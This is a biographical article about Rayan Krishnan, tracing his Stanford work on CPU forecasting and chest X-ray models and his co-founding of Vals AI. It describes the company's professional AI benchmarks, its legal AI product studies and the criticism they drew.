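# Rayan Krishnan: from Stanford to co-founding and leading Vals AI

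## Stanford and early research, 2020 to 2023

Rayan Krishnan is the co-founder and chief executive of Vals AI, a San Francisco company that tests how well artificial intelligence does professional work. He and Langston Nashold, who both studied computer science at Stanford University, launched it in April 2024. Vals AI describes itself as an independent evaluator of whether AI models can do the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors. An independent evaluator does not build or sell the models it tests, but it can have commercial ties to their makers. Sacra, a company-research firm, reports in its profile *Vals AI* that the laboratories that build the models are among Vals AI's customers.

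Krishnan's published work began in 2020, while he was a student, and most of it concerned software that reads chest X-rays.

### How AI testing works

Vals AI mainly tests large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce text and can also carry out tasks. Its basic tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which lets testers compare many models on the same work. A score means little without a baseline, which is the score of a simple method or a group of people. On a four-option multiple-choice accounting exam, guessing gets about 25 per cent, so a model that gets 30 per cent is barely better than guessing, and one that gets 80 per cent may still do worse than a practising accountant.

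Scores are also less reliable when a test has fewer questions. If a model gets 60 per cent right on 200 questions, the standard error (a measure of how much the score could vary by chance with the choice of questions) is about 3.5 percentage points, so a two-point lead over a rival is weak evidence that the model is better. Vals AI therefore reports standard errors alongside its scores.

Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Saturation occurs when the leading models all score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Contamination occurs when test questions or answers leak into a model's training data, so that the model can score well by recall. The usual defence is a private test set, which the tester withholds from the public and from model developers. For most of its own benchmarks, Vals AI keeps three sets of questions: a public sample, a larger private set that it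 licenses to companies for their own checks, and a test set that it never releases. Its published scores for those benchmarks come only from the test set. Outsiders therefore cannot inspect the questions behind a published score and have to trust the company that wrote them.

### Education

Both founders studied computer science at Stanford, according to *Investing in Vals* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a post by partners at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in the company. Krishnan's GitHub page includes a final project for a Stanford programming course that applied PageRank, an algorithm for ranking pages by the links between them, to Wikipedia's articles on philosophers.

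Accounts differ on whether Krishnan finished his master's degree. *Startup Aims to Revolutionise AI Testing with Independent Evaluation System* (tech360.tv, 2024), which summarises a Bloomberg report from the week of the launch, says that he and Nashold dropped out of an AI-focused master's programme to start the company. QA Financial's *Industry on a mission*, from about the same time, says that Krishnan, Nashold and their colleague Rez Havaei completed the programme first. Neither article quotes Krishnan on the point, and neither is a strong source. The tech360.tv article is second-hand, and the site discloses that it uses AI to help present its stories. QA Financial quoted Nashold, though not about the degree, and got Havaei's first name wrong. The dropout account is probably better sourced because it traces back to Bloomberg's reporting, but the question remains open. *Announcing Our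 Investment in Vals* (2026), a post by another investor, 8VC, uses the phrase "out of Stanford", which fits either account.

Krishnan's work history before Vals AI is harder to find than Nashold's. On the recruitment site Wellfound, Nashold's entry lists Hudson River Trading, Meta, NVIDIA, Snap and Salesforce as former employers, while Krishnan's lists none.

### Forecasting processor use

The founders' first joint paper began as coursework for CS 229, Stanford's machine learning course. In *Using LSTM and SARIMA Models to Forecast Cluster CPU Usage* (2020), Nashold and Krishnan tried to predict how busy a data centre's processors would be. A cloud provider that can predict demand can add or release machines in advance.

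A researcher at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, gave Nashold and Krishnan about two weeks of minute-by-minute records of processor use, on a scale from 0 to 100, from 50 clusters of machines. Some clusters stayed near zero, others ran at a steady high load, and a few switched on and off. Nashold and Krishnan averaged the readings into 20-minute points and set two tasks, forecasting the next hour (three points) and forecasting the final fifth of the record (about three days).

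They compared two models, SARIMA and an LSTM (long short-term memory network). SARIMA is a statistical method that forecasts from a weighted sum of recent values and its own recent errors, plus similar terms from one season earlier. Here the season was a day, so the load at noon today helped to predict the load at noon tomorrow. The LSTM is a neural network that carries a memory from one step to the next, with adjustable gates that control how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new reading to add. It took in two hours of data and forecast the next hour. They also tested two naive baselines, one that repeated the last value seen and one that always predicted the average of past values.

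The main yardstick was mean absolute error, the average size of the miss regardless of direction:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |\hat{y}_t - y_t|$$

Here $\hat{y}_t$ is the forecast at time $t$, $y_t$ the true value and $n$ the number of forecasts. If the forecasts for one hour are 20, 22 and 25, and the true loads are 24, 22 and 19, the misses are 4, 0 and 6, and the error is about 3.3 points. Nashold and Krishnan also calculated percentage error, but found it misleading for idle clusters, because dividing by a load close to zero turns a small miss into a large percentage. On one series, an average miss of 5.18 points was a percentage error of 142 per cent.

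Their direct comparison gave these mean absolute errors:

| Model | Next hour | Three days |
|---|---|---|
| SARIMA | 5.38 | 8.64 |
| LSTM | 3.49 | 10.6 |
| Naive mean | 9.73 | 10.51 |

Over three days, SARIMA's error was about 18 per cent lower than the naive mean's, while the LSTM's was very slightly higher. Over one hour, the LSTM was clearly ahead.

The one-hour comparison is less reliable than it looks in the table. Nashold and Krishnan put the naive mean's one-hour error at 6.54 in their discussion of SARIMA, which would make SARIMA's advantage about 18 per cent there too, but at 16.78 in their discussion of the LSTM. The gap is so large that they almost certainly tested the baseline on different data each time. SARIMA took about 45 minutes to fit a single series, so they made one forecast per series and scored it on three points. The LSTM trained in about 30 seconds, and they scored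 it on many forecasts per series by sliding a window along the test data. The averages for both models appear to cover all 50 series, so the mismatch lies in the number of forecasts per series. An appendix shows 14 SARIMA results, but those average 5.97 over three days and 4.03 over one hour, so they cannot be the source of the figures in the table.

The win rates have much the same problem. The LSTM beat the naive mean on 96 per cent of the series and SARIMA on 68 per cent, but SARIMA's figure comes from an earlier run on hourly data. The paper acknowledges part of this, noting that running SARIMA without averaging the data first would allow a more accurate comparison.

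Individual series better show why the models differed. On a cluster with a strong daily rhythm, SARIMA's three-day error was 3.65, against 9.83 for the naive mean. On a cluster that switched on and off, SARIMA did worse than the naive mean, 67.75 against 50.09, because it had fitted a rising trend that did not exist. Nashold and Krishnan recommended the LSTM for predicting peak demand over the next hour, which was Microsoft's main goal, and shared the findings with the Azure team. Li and colleagues later wrote that the founders had worked together on "real-world measurement problems" years before Vals AI, presumably referring in part to this paper.

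### Testing software that reads X-rays

In the same year Krishnan joined a project in the Stanford group around Andrew Ng and Pranav Rajpurkar that was much closer to what Vals AI does now. Most software for reading chest X-rays is trained on clean digital images, but clinics in many poorer countries still use film, and a doctor who wants a second opinion may photograph the film with a phone and send the picture by message. The project produced *CheXphoto* (Phillips, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark that tests whether the software works on such photos.

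The team started from CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. They used a phone on a tripod to photograph 10,507 of them from a monitor, varying the room, lighting and angle, and a physician took another 1,000 pictures by hand. For the test, they photographed 668 X-rays from 500 other patients and kept those pictures private. Developers submitted their code, and the team ran it on the hidden images and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Vals AI's private test sets work on the same principle. Krishnan was fourth of thirteen authors, so he knew this design firsthand, but nothing shows that it was his idea.

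*CheXphotogenic* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up that Krishnan did not co-author, tested eight existing models on the benchmark's phone photos without further tuning. Several did worse than on the digital originals, although some still performed about as well as radiologists.

Krishnan had a larger part in the next study, as one of three equal first authors. *CheXbreak* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2021) examined when ten of the best models on the CheXpert leaderboard fail. For each model and each of five medical conditions, the team tested whether facts about the patient or the scan predicted a wrong answer. The patient's age did so in 24 of the 50 combinations, far more than chance would produce. Having a side view of the chest did so in two, about what chance would produce at the 5 per cent significance level. Even for age, the averages across all ten models were too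 uncertain for the team to claim a general trend.

They then trained a second layer of software to flag probable mistakes, using the models' outputs and the patient data. Given a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, the best version rated the wrong one as more suspect about 88 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the team reversed the answers that looked most doubtful, accuracy rose only slightly, by 0.008 for one condition and 0.003 for another on a scale from 0 to 1.

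### The shortage of expert labels

All of this work depended on doctors' time, because training a medical model on labelled examples requires someone qualified to label them for each new task. Radiologists had labelled the 700 examinations that Chen and colleagues used. A rule-based program had extracted the labels for CheXpert's far larger training set from written reports, but those labels were less reliable.

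In 2022 Krishnan, Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol published a review in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* of one way around this, self-supervised learning. In this method, a model trains on unlabelled data by predicting a hidden part of each example, such as a missing patch of an X-ray, from the rest. The model learns the general structure of such images, so it needs far fewer labelled examples to learn a particular diagnosis. Rajpurkar told the technology news site VentureBeat that medicine had perhaps 100 algorithms for very specific tasks and needed thousands, which labelling by hand could not deliver.

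The review covered the methods already in use in medicine and described models that combine several kinds of data, such as images and text, as promising. It also described unbiased training data as hard to collect. This remains a problem without labels, because removing them does not correct a skewed choice of patients. As evidence that the approach works, Rajpurkar pointed VentureBeat to a model from his own laboratory that was trained on X-rays paired with their written reports. It had detected diseases nearly as well as radiologists without any labelled examples.

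The Krishnan whom VentureBeat called a "student researcher" is very probably the same person who now runs Vals AI. The X-ray benchmark and the forecasting paper list the same Stanford email address for him, and his GitHub page displays the code for both. An automated bibliography, *Rayan Krishnan*, groups those papers with a finance benchmark that Vals AI published in 2025. The review is missing from that list, so the evidence linking him to it is his name and his repeated work with Rajpurkar.

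### Scoring written reports

Krishnan's last project from these years dealt with how to grade expert writing automatically, a problem Vals AI would later face in law and finance. *Evaluating Progress in Automatic Chest X-Ray Radiology Report Generation* (Yu, Endo and colleagues, 2022) examined software that writes a full radiology report from an image. Krishnan was one of three researchers who shared the main work equally. Developers usually scored this software with automatic measures of how closely its reports matched a radiologist's, but nobody had properly established whether a higher score meant a better report.

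The team used four automatic measures to find the closest matches to 50 real reports in a large archive, one match per measure for each report. Six radiologists then counted the errors in the 200 matches. BLEU, a popular measure that counts overlapping words, was poor at catching invented findings. The matches found with it contained about 0.8 false findings per report, compared with 0.4 for RadGraph F1, the team's new measure, which compares the medical facts in the two texts.

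The team combined these two measures into a score called RadCliQ. Its agreement with the radiologists' ranking was 0.522 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.500 for the best single measure. Even this small lead is probably overstated, since the team had fitted the combination to the same 200 reports. Yu and colleagues published the final version in the journal *Patterns* in September 2023, and the score has since become a standard measure in the field. A later survey, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, ranks RadCliQ closest to human judgement among the measures it covers. However, human judgement was itself inconsistent, as the six radiologists often gave the same report different scores.

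## Founding Vals AI and its first benchmarks, 2023 to 2024

Krishnan had probably already started Vals AI when the radiology paper appeared in *Patterns* in September 2023. *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores in first major industry GenAI benchmarking* (2025), a Legal IT Insider article that quotes Krishnan at length, dates the founding to August 2023. Sacra dates it to 2024, as does Legaltech Hub, a research company that later worked with Vals AI. The dates are compatible if these two sources count from the public launch. According to tech360.tv, the founders ran a small preview early in 2024 and launched on 11 April.

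Krishnan became chief executive and Nashold chief technology officer. Sources disagree about Rez Havaei's role. tech360.tv calls Havaei the founding engineer, a title that start-ups usually give to an early technical hire. QA Financial names Havaei, Krishnan and Nashold as the three people who launched the company. A third article, *Vals.ai aims to revolutionize AI evaluation with an independent, standardized testing system*, calls Havaei a founder in the opening summary and the founding engineer in the text. Founding engineer is the likelier title, since Wellfound listed only Krishnan and Nashold as founders in November 2024. Havaei's later role is unclear, and 8VC's 2026 account of the company's origins mentions only Krishnan and Nashold.

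The company still had ten people at most, according to Wellfound. It relied on Stanford researchers and outside specialists in accounting, law and finance to help write its tests.

### The case for a neutral tester

The founders argued that buyers had no neutral way to check what developers claimed about their models. Developers ran their own tests and published the scores, and Nashold told QA Financial that they often picked datasets that suited them. Some developers were also critical of quality testing. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, had called it "a broken system", and Anthropic had acknowledged that it was still "very limited".

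Krishnan also raised the problem of contamination, which Nashold said often happened by accident.

One popular alternative at the time was a public leaderboard run by the research group LMSYS, which ranked models by users' votes on their answers. Users wrote their own prompts, so the questions kept changing. But *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that nobody controlled who voted or how much they knew, and that developers could tune their models on the part of the data LMSYS had released. Votes are also a weak check on professional work, because someone who does not know tax law may prefer a fluent wrong answer.

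Krishnan also said that nobody yet knew whether the models suited real work in fields such as law and healthcare. He compared them to "a kid that's gone to a good liberal arts school". Nobody would expect such a graduate to file their taxes, he said, but with a little more training they could become a tax expert. The quotation is probably genuine. It comes from the article that gives Havaei both titles, which appears to be a rewrite of Bloomberg's launch report, and tech360.tv paraphrases the same comparison and credits Bloomberg.

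The comparison is fairly optimistic, since it treats professional skill as a short course on top of a general education. The launch tests could support only the first half of the comparison, because they showed that general-purpose models were poor at tax but did not compare them with versions trained for tax work.

### The first four tests

Vals AI launched with leaderboards for four tests, three of them new. The fullest descriptions of the tests are on the company's web pages from November 2024, so some of the examples below may date from after the launch.

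CorpFin tested whether a model could answer questions about a commercial credit agreement, the contract under which a bank lends to a large company. Some questions only required finding a fact, such as the name of the borrower's lawyers. Others required arithmetic, a definition from another part of the contract, or knowledge of jargon. One was whether the contract contained a "Chewy Blocker", a clause meant to stop a subsidiary from being released from its debt obligations. In an example Vals AI published, the model had to say how much the borrower could draw and in which currencies. The full answer was $400 million in US or Canadian dollars, with no more than $50 million in Canadian dollars. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model at the time, gave the limit on Canadian dollars, but OpenAI's GPT-4 left it out.

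TaxEval covered US tax. Half of its questions were on calculation and half on general knowledge, such as how a company's accounting method affects its tax. A simple calculation question might ask for the effective tax rate (tax as a share of reported profit) of a company that reports a profit of $500,000, including $20,000 of tax-exempt interest. The company's taxable income is $480,000, so at the federal rate of 21 per cent it owes $100,800, and its effective rate is about 20.2 per cent.

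The worked example in Vals AI's *TaxEval Benchmark* tests public-sector accounting rather than tax. A city council is setting up a library fund, expects fees to cover 55 per cent of the library's needs, and wants to calculate net income every year. The model must name the right type of fund. The expected answer was an enterprise fund, which governments use for services that charge their users. GPT-4 got it right, and Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini got it wrong. Vals AI conceded that "special revenue fund" could also be right, but marked it as incorrect because an enterprise fund was the better choice. Several of the benchmark's listed topics, such as discontinued operations and impaired assets, also come from financial reporting, so TaxEval was closer to an accounting exam than to preparing a tax return.

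Vals AI worked with SpeedLegal, a start-up that sells contract-review software, on its contract-law test, ContractLaw. The test used five types of contract, including employment and non-disclosure agreements, and had three tasks: finding the clause on a given subject, judging whether a clause met a client's standard, and rewriting one that did not. In the rewriting example in Vals AI's *ContractLaw Benchmark*, a non-disclosure agreement had to run for three years or until the parties signed a definitive agreement, whichever came first. GPT-4 kept both conditions, while Claude 3 Opus copied the client's standard text, which was not enough.

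LegalBench was already an open benchmark, a large collection of legal reasoning tasks from many contributors. The tasks include spotting legal issues, recalling rules, predicting outcomes and recognising what an argument is for. Nearly all are multiple choice. Vals AI's *LegalBench Benchmark* reproduces one of the few open-ended questions, which asks where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The expected answer was Rule 4, which covers the first notice of a lawsuit, but Claude 3 Opus cited Rule 5, which covers later filings.

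### Results at launch

Vals AI ran 15 models and ranked them on accuracy, cost and speed. *Benchmarks for Industry* (2024), an article in the newsletter The Batch, recorded these scores as of 11 April 2024:

| Test | First place | Third place |
|---|---|---|
| CorpFin | GPT-4, 64.8% | Claude 3 Sonnet, 61.4% |
| TaxEval | GPT-4, 54.5% | Claude 3 Sonnet, 37.1% |
| ContractLaw | Claude 3 Opus, 74.0% | Claude 3 Sonnet, 67.6% |
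| LegalBench | Claude 3 Opus, 77.7% | Gemini Pro 1.0, 73.6% |

Claude 3 Opus narrowly beat GPT-4 on the two legal tests. Every model was weakest on tax, where Gemini Pro scored just under 32 per cent. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

### What the scores could tell a buyer

The scores were most useful as a warning. An accounting firm could see that the best model got almost half of the TaxEval questions wrong, reason enough not to use it unsupervised. No model led on every test, so a developer's general claim to have the best model was a poor guide to any particular job. The cost figures also helped. On the November 2024 version of the tax leaderboard, GPT-4o Mini scored 54.2 per cent, compared with 60.5 per cent for GPT-4, but cost no more than a fiftieth as much.

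Small gaps in score were much weaker evidence that one model was better than another. On CorpFin, 3.4 points separated first place from third. Vals AI's 2024 page gave neither the number of questions nor a standard error, but if the benchmark had 200 questions, the standard error on GPT-4's score alone would be about as large as that gap. On ContractLaw, Vals AI itself wrote that the differences between most of the GPT-4 models were probably random.

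The scores also depended on how a model handled the rules of the test. When asked to judge whether contract clauses met a standard, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released after the launch, gave the same answer almost every time. Half of the clauses met the standard, so it scored about 50 per cent on that task. Its overall score fell to 61.7 per cent, well below the 72.4 per cent of the smaller GPT-4o Mini. On LegalBench, Google's content filter blocked many of Gemini's answers, and Vals AI counted those as failures. This was fair to buyers, who cannot use a blocked answer, but it made the score a poor measure of how well Gemini understood law.

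CorpFin had a more awkward problem with refusals, because only attempted answers could earn points. Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, did surprisingly well, largely because it always attempted an answer where others reported that the text was incomplete. A bank might well prefer a model that reports when it cannot find a clause, but the accuracy score did not reflect that preference.

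CorpFin also left out much of the job, which is finding the relevant pages in a credit agreement that can run to 300 pages. Vals AI gave every model only as much text as the one with the smallest capacity could take, about two to four pages, and made sure that those pages contained the answer. The company acknowledged this on its page and said that it planned a test with longer documents. Vals AI's *CorpFin (v2) Benchmark*, which had replaced the original by early 2025 and which the company retired in 2026, added tasks with about 80 pages or more. The best early score on it was 63.1 per cent, compared with 76.4 per cent on the original in November 2024. The questions and some of the models had also changed, so the longer documents may explain only part of the drop.

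A more basic gap was that Vals AI's pages for the four tests give no score for lawyers, bankers or accountants on the same questions, so a buyer could not tell whether 64.8 per cent was worse than a junior banker would score. The company's later study of legal AI products did include a group of lawyers.

The datasets were only partly protected against contamination. Nashold said two of the four were completely private. The Batch reported that the datasets were not publicly available, but that cannot have been true of LegalBench, since the same article calls it open. Models scored highest on LegalBench at launch. Contamination may have contributed, but easier questions or the multiple-choice format could explain the high scores just as well.

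*Benchmarks for Industry* presented the trade-off fairly, saying that open benchmarks allow public scrutiny and private ones give some protection against leaks and cherry-picking. The Batch is not entirely detached, however. Andrew Ng founded its publisher, DeepLearning.AI, and both Vals AI founders had worked in his research groups at Stanford, which the article does not mention.

Even scores on the same test were not always comparable over time. Between April and November 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet's TaxEval score rose from 37.1 to 48.0 per cent, while its ContractLaw score stayed at 67.6. The model itself had probably not changed, so Vals AI had most likely altered the tax questions, the instructions or the grading. Comparing GPT-4's 54.5 per cent at launch with the 83.5 per cent that OpenAI's o1-preview reached by November would therefore exaggerate the progress.

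The progress was still large. On the November leaderboard alone, o1-preview scored 23 points higher than GPT-4. Because o1-preview was a general-purpose model built to reason before answering, its lead suggests that better general reasoning could supply much of what Krishnan had expected from specialist training. In *Series A*, Krishnan (2026) wrote that the founders had predicted from the start that models would improve faster than people could build new tests. Launch coverage does not record that prediction, but the tax scores were already moving in that direction within seven months.

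### Early funding

By the time it launched, Vals AI had raised a pre-seed round, the earliest stage of venture funding, from the investment firm Pear VC and money from a scout for Sequoia, according to tech360.tv. Scouts are people who make small investments for a venture firm, so this was a weaker endorsement than an investment by Sequoia's own partners. Nashold did not disclose the amount.

Vals AI then raised a seed round. 8VC confirmed in August 2026 that it had led the round but gave no date or amount. Sacra lists a $5 million seed round in April 2024, with investment from 8VC, Pear VC, Sequoia Capital and Bloomberg Beta, an investment fund backed by the media company Bloomberg. Clera, a recruitment site, calls the April round pre-seed, and Wellfound dates the seed round to July 2024.

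July is the more likely date. The April launch coverage mentions only Pear VC and the Sequoia scout, and in November Wellfound still marked the company as having raised money within the past six months, which would rule out April. Sacra has probably merged two rounds into one. If so, the $5 million may be the total for both. Wellfound also gives $5 million as the total raised. Bloomberg's newsletter covered the company on the day it opened to the public, and if the July date is right, Bloomberg Beta probably invested after that story ran.

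The investors were backing Vals AI's plan to go beyond public leaderboards and sell software that would automatically audit AI applications and certify that they were ready for use. In its Wellfound profile, Vals AI wrote that companies had to hire people to check a model's output by hand, which it called "prohibitively expensive and slow".

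## Testing legal AI products and a public role in legal technology, 2024 to 2025

Vals AI's launch tests compared models, but law firms mostly buy finished products. A legal AI product combines one or more models with instructions, document search and sometimes a database of case law, so it can perform much better or worse than its underlying models alone. In 2024 Vals AI announced a study of these products, with help from Legaltech Hub, several large US law firms and five vendors. In the announcement, included in LegalTechTalk's *Vals AI, the LLM evaluator, Announces a Market-First Legal AI Benchmarking Study*, Krishnan called the study "the natural next step" after the company's LegalBench results.

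Law firms had little reliable evidence about legal AI tools. A Stanford University study had suggested that the tools hallucinate more than 17 per cent of the time. Krishnan told Legal IT Insider that Vals AI had already begun its own work, but that the Stanford results left many firms "very confused" and pushed the company to do more. According to the same article, people in the industry saw the Stanford questions as contrived, and the researchers had tested the products without the vendors' consent. Krishnan wanted to use questions from law firms and get permission and full access from the vendors.

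### How the study worked

The law firms wrote the test, supplying documents that were public or not confidential, questions about them, and model answers. LawSites' *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that the study included eight firms, four of them anonymous, and more than 500 samples of legal work. Krishnan spoke of ten firms from the US and the UK.

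Vendors chose whether to take part and which tasks to enter. They gave Vals AI technical help in using their products correctly. They could withdraw after seeing their results, but Vals AI would make the withdrawal public.

Cognia, a company that provides legal services to firms and businesses, supplied the lawyers for the human baseline. The lawyers received the tasks as ordinary client requests and did not know they were part of a study, a sensible precaution because people often work differently when they know they are being tested.

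Vals AI's software then compared each answer with the model answer, without information about who had written the answer being marked. The announcement described a rubric that covered accuracy, usefulness, citations, style and format. Vals AI planned to have law librarians mark the legal research answers instead, and later moved those answers into a separate report.

### The February 2025 report

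Vals AI published the first Vals Legal AI Report on 27 February 2025. It covered four products: Harvey's assistant, Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, vLex's Vincent AI, and Oliver from the start-up Vecflow. The seven tasks were extracting data from documents, answering questions about documents, summarising documents, analysing transcripts, building chronologies, redlining (marking changes to a contract) and doing research in EDGAR, the public database of US company filings.

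Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) reproduces the report's summary, which includes these scores:

| Task | Best AI product | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about documents | Harvey, 94.8% | 70.1% |
| Chronologies | Harvey, 80.2% | 80.2% |
| EDGAR research | Oliver, 55.2% | 70.1% |

At least one product also beat the lawyers on extraction, summaries and transcripts. The lawyers scored highest on redlining, with 79.7 per cent. The products were between six and 80 times faster than the lawyers.

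According to the summary, CoCounsel also beat the lawyers by more than 10 points on the four tasks it entered. That figure must be an average, because no product did better than the lawyers on chronologies, one of the four tasks. In the published scores, CoCounsel's whole lead came from answering questions about documents and summarizing them, and it was level with the lawyers on extraction and chronologies combined.

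In its press release, republished by LexBlog (2025), Vals AI wrote that AI was outperforming lawyers "but only in the easy cases". This was a fair reading of the results, although there was little evidence on harder work. Oliver was the only product entered for EDGAR research, so its result is weak evidence about other products. The scoring also penalised caution, as it had in the CorpFin launch test. Vincent AI lost points for declining to answer when it lacked the data, even though the report praised it for doing so.

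### The October 2025 report on legal research

The second report, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), came out in mid-October and covered only legal research. It compared three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Including general-purpose products had been the change most often requested of Vals AI.

Law firms again wrote the questions. There were 200, but Vals AI later dropped one because it named the wrong jurisdiction. The team asked each product every question at least three times during July 2025, with no follow-ups. The baseline lawyers came from a US law firm this time. They had two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI.

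The biggest change was in the marking. Lawyers and law librarians now scored every answer by hand, without knowing who had produced it. They gave up to 3 points for accuracy, up to 3 for the authority of the sources and up to 2 for presentation. At least two people marked each answer, and Vals AI averaged their points and converted them to a percentage:

$$\text{Score} = 50 \times \frac{A}{3} + 40 \times \frac{S}{3} + 10 \times \frac{P}{2}$$

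Here $A$, $S$ and $P$ are the average points for accuracy, sources and presentation. An answer with 2 points for accuracy and full marks for the rest would score 33.3 + 40 + 10, or about 83 per cent.

One question asked whether the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency, has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations or trade associations. The model answer was that it generally has none, except over bodies that work for their members' financial benefit. It cited the Federal Trade Commission Act and two court decisions. The AI products explained the rule and its exceptions, citing relevant cases, and scored between 80 and 100 per cent. The lawyers relied on the definition in the Act and one court ruling, said little about the exceptions, and scored 18 per cent.

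The lawyers' answer may have been incomplete rather than wrong. Vals AI thought lawyers lost points throughout the study because their shorter, more direct answers often left out parts of the reference answer. A client might have preferred some of these shorter answers.

The lawyers did better than the AI products on another question, about a California law on sponsors who sell through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers understood that it was about selling securities and scored 100 per cent. The AI products scored between 3 and 80 per cent because they took it for a question about real estate or missed the right provision.

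Overall, the products scored between 74 and 78 per cent and the lawyers 69 per cent. The specialist products averaged 80 per cent on accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, while the lawyers scored 71 per cent, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The specialist products did better on sources, with 76 per cent against ChatGPT's 70. In this test, that gap was most of the benefit to a law firm of paying for a specialist product. The four products' scores were too close to rank them with much confidence.

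The widely repeated 31-point margin between AI products and lawyers does not fit Vals AI's other figures. Vals AI reported that the products beat the lawyers on 75 per cent of questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers won by an average of 9 points where they were ahead. These figures imply an overall lead of about 21 points for the products (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), but the actual lead was about seven. Vals AI must have calculated some of the figures on a different basis, so the 31-point margin is not a good guide to how far ahead the products were.

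### The missing vendors

Both reports lacked results for vendors that had declined to take part or had withdrawn. LexisNexis, one of the two largest legal research companies, took part in the first study but withdrew from everything except legal research after Vals AI had written the report. It told the legal press that a major upgrade to its product, Lexis+ AI, had made the analysis "out-of-date and inaccurate". Legal IT Insider predicted that readers would, "rightly or wrongly", take the withdrawal as a sign of poor results.

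The gap in participation was larger in October. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in and gave LawSites no reason. vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the benchmark was not designed for enterprise AI tools. In its report, Vals AI said that earlier participants had chosen not to be included but did not name them, which was less open than the policy it had announced for the first study.

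Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) argued that the study would have been far more valuable if it had included the companies whose products most lawyers use. If vendors can see their scores before deciding whether to publish them, the published scores will probably make legal AI look better than it is.

Vals AI responded that it tests products only with the vendor's explicit approval. It had also issued an open call and invited the most widely used research vendors. Krishnan argued for consent because a tester needs full access to use a product properly, which answers the complaint about the Stanford study. But it does not justify letting vendors withdraw once they know their scores. Vals AI could ask for permission at the start and publish whatever it finds. Fewer vendors would probably agree to that, and Krishnan had already described recruiting everyone for the first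 study as a "diplomatic mission". Vendors would apparently not take part at all without the right to withdraw, but that right is still open to the same objection.

vLex's complaint about the test itself was partly justified. Vals AI says that it tests products in the way their makers designed them to be used, but it also acknowledges that it used no follow-up questions and none of the products' workflow features. The one question that covered all 50 states shows why this matters. Every participant struggled with it, and Vals AI thought that a specialist workflow would have done much better.

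Vendors also complained that results were out of date by the time they appeared. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that Vals AI had collected the answers in July, three months before publication. The delay is a serious problem for a firm choosing between two products whose scores are a few points apart, but it matters less for the comparison with lawyers, since the products were more likely to have improved than worsened in the meantime.

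### Whether the lawyers were a fair baseline

The headlines about AI beating lawyers depended on which lawyers were tested and how they worked. Artificial Lawyer noted that the lawyers in the October study did not seem to have strong incentives to spend a long time on each question, or a supervising partner to send weak answers back. They took about 23 minutes per question on average. Vals AI had set out to measure "the average lawyer, unaided by generative AI", so the study compares AI with that lawyer working alone, not with the checked work that a good firm sends to a client.

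Elevate, a company that sells legal services and technology, published the most sustained criticism. Its *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (2025) argued that the February report left out so much about its methods that readers had to guess whether the results applied to their own work. It also noted that the report had claimed to be no more than a "vibe check" on quality. Elevate's second post, *Debunking the Myth* (2025), was aimed mainly at commentators who had declared AI "better than lawyers". It introduced a white paper, *Vibe Evaluation*, which uses the February report as a case study in how to evaluate legal AI more carefully.

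The October report addressed much of the complaint about transparency. Vals AI published the full marking guide, sample questions with scores, and a list of limitations, and disclosed that at least one participant was a customer. The lawyer baseline remained vague, because Vals AI described the lawyers as experienced in legal research but did not say how many there were or how senior they were.

The marking was also imperfect. ChatGPT did not attempt a question about campaign contribution limits, yet the evaluators gave it half a point on average, for what Vals AI called "unknown reasons".

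### What Krishnan argued in public

Krishnan began to appear regularly in the legal technology press through these two reports. In interviews about the February study, he presented independent testing mainly as a service to buyers. He told Artificial Lawyer that there was "a lot of mistrust in the market" and that firms had "pilot fatigue" from trying one tool after another. He expected firms to ask for some independent checks before starting a pilot.

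He also distinguished between work that lawyers should hand over to AI and work they should keep. He told Legal IT Insider that nobody with a calculator would multiply two three-digit numbers by hand, and that writing a one-paragraph summary was now similar. He considered redlining more sensitive and would not want his own lawyer to use an AI tool for it "out of the box". Both examples matched the February results.

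Artificial Lawyer asked whether the researchers had found what they were looking for. Krishnan replied that law firms had chosen the questions based on their own needs, so the test did not favour the vendors. Tara Waters, who led the project for Vals AI, made the same point. This answers the concern about the questions well, but the vendors' choice of tasks could still bias the results.

Krishnan hoped the study would lead to more adoption of legal AI, which he thought would make legal services more efficient and improve access to justice. He also said that public scores would motivate vendors to improve. The scores also gave vendors something to advertise. In *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work*, Thomson Reuters promotes CoCounsel's part in the February study, though the company stayed out of the October one. Vals AI also published a report on a single product from the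 October study, almost certainly Alexi. The report lists answers tailored to in-house lawyers among the product's strengths, but the study had not tested this because its questions came from private practice.

By October 2025 Krishnan had shifted his emphasis to general-purpose models. He told Artificial Lawyer that they had become much better at using information on the web and avoiding hallucinations. He still saw gaps in their sources but thought these might continue to narrow. Waters pointed out that the study had not tested research for court filings, where public chatbots had caused the most trouble. The report counted more than 370 cases worldwide in which practitioners had submitted AI-assisted filings with false citations or incorrect analysis.

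### Legal tests in 2026

Three legal benchmarks that Vals AI released in 2026 tested models rather than products. This largely avoids the problem of reluctant vendors, because a tester can usually buy access to a model like any other customer. But the benchmarks give law firms no new scores for the products that were missing in 2025.

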